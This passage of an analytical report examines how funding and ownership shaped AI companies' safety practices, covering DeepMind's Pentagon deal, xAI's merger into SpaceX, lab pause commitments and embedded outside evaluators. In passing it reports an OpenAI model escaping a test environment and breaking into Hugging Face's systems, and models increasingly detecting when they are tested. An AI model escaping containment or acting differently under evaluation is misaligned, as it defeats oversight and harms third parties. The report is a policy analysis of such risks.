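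Google reportedly accepted looser terms with the Pentagon than OpenAI did. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its own. Anthropic refused such a deal, and the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. So the lab with the richest and most patient parent gave up more control than two labs that were still raising money.

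Google can't have needed the contract to survive, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the decision. It may have wanted a large customer's goodwill, or expected rivals to take the work if it refused. Palantir took over Project Maven after Google left.

DeepMind's staff had no formal way to stop the deal. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who later resigned over it, collected signatures from more than 250 colleagues on a petition and proposed a review body. Hassabis told Turner to send the proposal to two senior policy staff, and by Turner's account it went no further before Google signed the deal. Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed, but Turner replies that Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the ban on weapons. In May 2026, DeepMind employees trying to form a union asked for an independent ethics body, much like the one DeepMind had reportedly secured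 twelve years earlier.

Google's internal reviews sometimes stop a project. The Next Web reports that Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone-swarm programme in February 2026 after an ethics review, although the company officially cited a lack of resources. But Google runs those reviews itself, and it can accept their advice on one project and still sign a broader contract two months later.

An independent DeepMind might have signed the Pentagon deal too. OpenAI accepted a similar contract even though a non-profit appoints its directors, and refusing would have been very costly for DeepMind if it had a year of cash left. But the sale to Google removed the chance that someone outside the company could block the deal, and Google's patience as an investor did not make up for that.

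### Three start-ups that lost their founders

Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi. Amazon did much the same with Adept, which was building AI agents for office work. Google hired the founders and some of the researchers of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. Each large company also licensed the start-up's technology.

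The start-ups probably made these deals because all three had trained their own models, which was becoming far more expensive every year. As a result, Suleyman, who had left DeepMind and co-founded Inflection, was working at a large technology company for a second time.

After a deal like this, the original company still exists and usually keeps its products and users. It generally remains liable for harm from what it has already released. The larger company doesn't take on that liability just by hiring people and paying for a licence. Victims can try to sue the larger company as well, but they would have to show that its own actions contributed to the harm.

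This can leave a product with an owner that has little reason to make it safer. Suppose a start-up pays most of its licence fee to its investors and keeps $50 million. One of its products could cause $200 million of harm, and an $8 million precaution would cut the chance of that by 6 percentage points. The precaution is worth $12 million to an owner that could pay the whole claim, but only $3 million to the start-up, which can't lose more than it has. A company that had bought the start-up outright would therefore pay for the precaution, but the start-up would not.

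There is little evidence about whether the technology went to more careful companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all on METR's list of developers with published safety policies, and none of the three start-ups is. But METR drew up that list more than a year after the deals, when the start-ups had lost the people most likely to build a frontier model. They might have written safety policies if they had kept trying to build one.

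The large companies' policies also don't cover every danger. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets requirements for highly capable models and leaves weaker ones to the company's general AI rules. A chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to self-harm could be far too weak to fall under such a policy. Nobody seems to have published how many safety staff moved in each deal, or how many stayed with the old products.

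### Grok moves to SpaceX

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was burning $1 billion a month before the merger, according to a Financial Times report that Semafor cites. An xAI investor told the newspaper that Musk "couldn't leave xAI alone". Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) adds that it had billions of dollars in debt and scant revenue. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, agreed to buy it on 2 February 2026, in what Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, describes as a step toward a stock-market listing.

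xAI's staff, Grok models and data centres all moved to SpaceX. The merger is an unusually useful case because it gave xAI a much longer runway while Musk remained in charge of how to use it.

xAI had a poor reputation for safety by then. In late 2025, users had flooded Musk's social network X with sexualised images that Grok had made of real people without their consent. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee as saying, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." Devin Kim, an engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). These are the accounts of people who left, and no court has ruled on Kim's claims in the reporting so far.

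Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure eight days after the merger. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that six of the 12 founders had left by then. Four of them had left before the merger, so it can't be the main cause of the departures. Musk said some people had to go in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

The published safety policy changed more clearly. xAI issued one version five weeks before the merger (xAI, 2025) and another that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026).

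| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Malicious use and loss of control | The same, plus harmful manipulation |
| Conditions for release | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and is dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in an honesty test | xAI judges the remaining risks "acceptable", with no figures for what that means |
| Outside help in finding the dangerous steps | Names SecureBio, RAND and two other bodies | Names nobody |
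| Cyberattacks | Grok is weaker than a human professional, so basic refusals are enough | Frontier models can help attackers, so xAI adds filters and monitoring |

The later version describes a more thorough process, requiring xAI to evaluate models before public release and carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. But it gives outsiders less to check. Although the old limits were lax enough to pass a model that was dishonest 49% of the time, anyone who ran the same test could have found out if xAI broke them.

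SpaceX's ownership probably didn't cause the additions. The new version cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as the source of its four categories of danger. European regulators would have wanted the same changes from an independent xAI.

Two days before the new policy took effect, Musk said that xAI would release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year (IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026)). At that pace, with one full assessment a year, up to 11 of every 12 new models would get only smaller evaluations before release. SpaceX has enough money to wait, so the schedule seems to reflect Musk's wish to catch up with rivals rather than a shortage of cash.

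There is some sign of better safeguards. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that Grok 4.7, released in September, set records on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity. Those tests don't cover deception or sexualised images, which caused xAI's worst scandal.

SpaceX's listing is another possible influence. Kim filed the lawsuit days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, according to *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) on the Chinese site 凤凰网科技. Investors may want more testing if they fear lawsuits, or faster releases if they fear that Grok is falling behind. The merger, the planned listing and the new policy all came within five months, so their effects are hard to separate.

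### Did the technology reach more careful owners?

| | Google, with DeepMind | Microsoft, Amazon and Google, with the three start-ups | SpaceX, with xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A detailed policy, now in its third version | Policies for frontier models; little on the products left behind | A fuller process with fewer limits that outsiders can check |
| Willingness to halt | Left a drone programme, then signed a broader military contract | No known case linked to the deals | No known case; planned monthly releases |
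| Candour with regulators | Mixed; gave a different reason for leaving the drone programme | Little public evidence | Publishes its policy and some results |
| Harm per unit of use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

DeepMind's technology probably went to an owner, Google, that was about as careful in testing models but less careful about who could use them. This judgement rests on one contract and one broken promise, and Google's reasons for both are mostly private. Musk remained in charge of xAI after its funding changed, and there is no clear sign that having money to last longer made him more cautious. Similarly, Cruise's leaders refused to ground its cars while GM was funding the company generously.

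There is too little evidence on the three start-ups to draw a conclusion. A fair test would compare how the same product behaved before and after its makers left, for example by counting harmful replies per million conversations, but none of the companies has published such a figure. Harm per user is the sign of caution that matters most to the public, and nobody can compare it before and after the sale, even for Google and xAI.

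### More developers, but few suppliers

The best available count shows that the number of AI developers has grown despite these deals. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that the number of developers at its "AI Economic Frontier" rose from two to eight in three years. The number of developers of language models of any quality rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. At that net gain of about 1.4 a month, new entrants would make up for the loss of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI in a little over two months.

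The OECD's frontier consists of the models that offer the best performance for their price, so a developer can reach it with a cheap model of middling ability. The eight developers at this frontier are therefore not equal rivals racing to build the most powerful AI. Still, the OECD finds that developers typically stay there for only a few months, which suggests that competition is fierce. Under most theoretical models of rival companies, that should increase the pressure to cut safety work.

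The merger of xAI and SpaceX did not reduce the number of frontier labs, because SpaceX had no lab of its own. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The purchase gave SpaceX coding data for training Grok and ownership of the company behind one of the tests on which SpaceX reported Grok 4.7's results. Purchases like this join companies at different stages of the business, so they may not show up in a count of model developers. The OECD's count stops in April 2026, so it would not reflect any later fall in the number of labs.

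Concentration is much greater among suppliers. According to the OECD, three companies had 74% of the world's cloud computing market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for the chips that most AI models run on. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend $660 billion in 2026. Some of these companies also fund the labs they supply, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic.

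Many labs therefore depend on the patience of the same few cloud providers. If these providers cut their spending together, as investors in self-driving cars did in 2022, several labs could run short of money and computing power at once, a possibility the race models barely cover. The providers could also demand more caution, as the truck maker Paccar did when it asked Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat. But they earn more when labs train and release more models, and the three largest sell AI models of their own, so they have much less reason than Paccar to ask anyone to slow down.

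## AI companies' safety commitments as funding rose

DeepMind and xAI ended up with richer owners, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept raising rapidly growing sums from outside investors. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and announced a $110 billion round in February 2026, about 17 times as much. If a shortage of money were the main obstacle to safety work, OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety commitments should have become stronger over these years.

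| Period | Money | Safety commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Microsoft puts a reported $10 billion into OpenAI; Amazon promises Anthropic up to $4 billion | OpenAI pledges 20% of its computing power to one safety team; Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| 2024 | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion | OpenAI disbands the team |
| 2025 | OpenAI announces a $40 billion round; Anthropic raises $13 billion in one round | OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival does; 12 companies publish or update safety policies |
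| January to August 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion; OpenAI announces $110 billion | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone; OpenAI slows work on its Astra model |
| September to December 2026 | Anthropic raises $107 billion in and alongside its listing | Labs call for slower development, sign the White House Accord and let in outside evaluators |

The labs mostly weakened commitments that would have required computing power or time, and strengthened those that let outsiders monitor them. Astra is the main exception.

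Funding rose almost continuously, so there is no year of scarce funding to compare with the years when it was plentiful. Over the same period, models became more capable and the public became more alarmed, and either change could have affected safety practice regardless of what investors did.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. This is still the clearest promise of safety investment by a frontier lab, because it named a quantity.

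OpenAI's safety pledge covered a fifth of the computing power it had in mid-2023. Because the company kept buying more, that amount became a smaller share of its total. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled by the following summer, the pledge would have come to less than 7% of the new total.

OpenAI's safety team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, apparently didn't get even the computing power it was promised. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and that it never received the promised share. Sam Altman replied to Leike that he was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI has not published figures for what the team received, so the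 size of the shortfall is unknown.

OpenAI was short of computing power in those months, though not of money. Chips used by the safety team weren't available to train or run products, which ChatGPT's success had made very valuable. The metal mines faced the same conflict between safety and production when prices rose.

### Promises to stop

Anthropic's first scaling policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, after raising $30 billion earlier that month, it adopted a version that did not commit it to pause if its rivals continued development. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace.

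OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. It said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that the adjustment didn't raise the overall risk by much, and announce the change publicly.

In June 2026, Anthropic repeated its case against pausing alone. Quartz (2026) reports that the company wanted several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. Gan's model, in which one careful lab achieves little alone, gives this argument some support. But the argument also suits a company that would rather not stop, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab is waiting for its rivals or using them as an excuse.

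The labs' staff also named competition as the obstacle. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a shared slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. More patient investors would not obviously help two labs whose leaders say they can't slow down alone.

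### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic from OpenAI, resigned in early September 2026. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build models that can improve themselves, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Leike had also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Coxon's accusation is harder for Anthropic to dismiss than a rival's, because Coxon had worked at both companies and was leaving about ten weeks before a listing that made many colleagues rich. It is still one researcher's judgement, and doesn't show how much either company spent on safety.

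A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that labs had to slow the improvement of their models so that prevention could keep up. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, cautions that the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to Coxon. Still, it reads as a partial concession, because Amodei accepted that development was going too fast but maintained that Anthropic had always put "a substantial fraction" of its efforts into studying and reducing the risks.

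The same day, Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier AI development, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. In a second article, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counts four leading labs that endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, even if it meant less growth.

The essay committed Anthropic to only one step it would take alone, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The other steps depended on other labs or on governments.

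Some critics saw a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for concentrating power in Anthropic's hands. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that an earlier call for a slowdown, in June, came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. A general slowdown tends to protect whoever is ahead. But a company about to sell shares also takes a risk when it tells buyers that its industry could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic had been warning of such dangers long before it filed.

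OpenAI's treatment of Astra is better evidence of caution than any of these statements. Berkowitz reports that in August the company said it would slow the model's development because of cybersecurity concerns. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, adds that in the week before the essay OpenAI delayed the launch to strengthen safeguards and ensure the model met a critical security threshold. A delay costs money, and OpenAI chose this one before its rivals had agreed to do anything similar. It also had a strong private reason to be careful, because one of its models had earlier escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A second breach could have been far more damaging for OpenAI.

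### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that the two-page document asks for:

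- controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Trump himself called them "morally binding." *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices.

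The four layers do not include a safety budget, a minimum testing time or a limit on speed, so a lab could meet all four and still release models as fast as it liked. The board committee could matter most in the long run, because it would give some directors a duty to ask about testing when investors and managers want a launch.

### Letting outsiders in

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator. But the timing of the breach supports it, because a model can do harm inside a company's own network long before anyone sells it.

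For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

The autumn agreements went further, but by different amounts.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
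|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What each agreement covers |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord, a weaker promise shared by six companies, may therefore have given OpenAI a way out of its own stronger one. Mowshowitz hopes that the first phase will lead to fuller access.

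Even six evaluators with full access can't see everything at a company with 5,300 employees, or about 880 per evaluator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions. None of the agreements lets an evaluator stop a release. They influence labs through publicity, because a lab that expects a critical report has a reason to fix the problem first.

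Money could also compromise the evaluators. In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the labs, and take no payment that depends on what they find. The letter doesn't rule out a fixed fee, but METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies do give METR access and free use of their models, so it still depends on their goodwill, because a company can decline to renew the access.

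### Ratings, spending and testing time

Several outside organisations try to score AI companies on safety. The best-known ratings come from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that is funded by donations and campaigns for slower AI development. A panel of outside experts grades each company using published evidence and the company's answers to a survey. From December 2024 to December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+ and OpenAI's from D+ to C+, the highest grade any company received.

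These grades were not higher for companies with wealthier or more patient funders. Google and Meta fund their AI from huge advertising businesses, yet in December 2025 Google DeepMind had a C and Meta a D, both below the two labs that depended on outside investors. This is only suggestive because there are so few companies. The institute's own views may make all its grades harsh, but they give it no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Google.

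A company's grade can also rise because it fills in a form more fully. When asked whether outsiders had tested its o3 model before release, OpenAI named government institutes in the United States and Britain and three private groups, and said they had received early versions as well as the final candidates. OpenAI did not say in its answer how many days the testers had.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies item by item on what they disclose. A general answer can score 0. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI 0 on how it acquires training data, even though the company named public sources, partners and users. The average score across companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though Stanford revised its questions between the two years. Over a year of record fundraising, companies' safety grades rose while their transparency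 scores fell, but neither index measures spending.

No frontier lab regularly publishes its safety staff, budget or share of computing power. Amodei's "substantial fraction" could be 5% or 30%.

Testing time could be a useful stand-in for safety investment, but the evidence is patchy. In April 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that some testers now had only days, whereas one recalled having six months to test GPT-4. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. It had announced a $40 billion funding round less than two weeks earlier, so an imminent cash shortage was not the reason for any hurry. Duball cites a later case, reported by The New York Times, in which company emails showed that executives had called for faster testing months before the Hugging Face breach and that staff warnings about security had gone unheeded.

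Automated tests can do in a day what once took weeks, so a shorter test isn't always worse. But Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often detect when they are being tested, which makes each day of testing less informative. The number of outside assessments has grown, with METR listing one in 2023, three in 2024 and nine in 2025, although the companies took no part in three of the nine, which covered Chinese models. The dates on that list don't show how long the tests took. METR's report on GPT-5 came out on launch day, while its report on GPT-4o came out almost three months after OpenAI released the model.

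### Has any leading lab run short of money?

OpenAI came closest to a funding deadline in 2025. SoftBank agreed to the full $40 billion round only if OpenAI changed the legal form of its commercial arm by the end of that year; otherwise the total would fall to $20 billion. The condition did not require a launch, and OpenAI met it in October. Even $20 billion would have been three times what OpenAI had raised the year before.

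xAI is a better candidate, since it was short of money when SpaceX bought it. But Musk still planned monthly releases after SpaceX had removed the shortage, so lack of cash was probably not the main reason for xAI's haste. The start-ups that really did run out of road, such as Inflection and Adept, were not among the leaders by then.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had to choose between safety work and survival. Their record since 2023 shows how they compete when they have plenty of money, but it can't show what either would cut if funding ran short. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* helps explain why ample funding wasn't enough. It treats financial distress as only one of several reasons companies take too little care. Another is the race for market share. A third is that safety research has large upfront costs, while much of the benefit goes to rivals, who can read the results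 for free. Investors can relieve financial distress, but more funding doesn't remove the other two reasons.

The timing of the commitments supports this reading. Labs made their strongest promises in September 2026, within weeks of a serious breach and a public resignation, and no change in their funding explains the timing. Uber's self-driving unit likewise made its main reforms after a death, with no change of owner.

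### Signs of a squeeze

Revenue growth is the first thing to watch, above all at OpenAI. It has postponed its listing, so it still depends on private investors, who invested expecting very fast growth. If growth slows while computing bills keep rising, OpenAI will have to accept worse terms, cut costs or sell more quickly. None of these would show in its safety policy at first.

The terms of the next funding rounds may be more revealing than their size. A tranche that depends on launching a model by a given date would put the same kind of pressure on a lab that SoftBank's $1.35 billion put on Cruise. A tranche that depends on a clean report from outside evaluators would create the opposite pressure, but it would also give someone a strong financial reason to try to influence the evaluators' findings.

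Embedded evaluation costs a lab little cash, so a lab is more likely to end it to reassure nervous investors, who could be alarmed by a bad report, than to save money. Warning signs would include longer redactions, narrower agreements, OpenAI's failure to start a second phase, and layoffs that fell mainly on safety staff. Amodei said on listing day that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", NPR reported. A delay like Astra's would test that resolve more at a lab whose investors had started to refuse funding.
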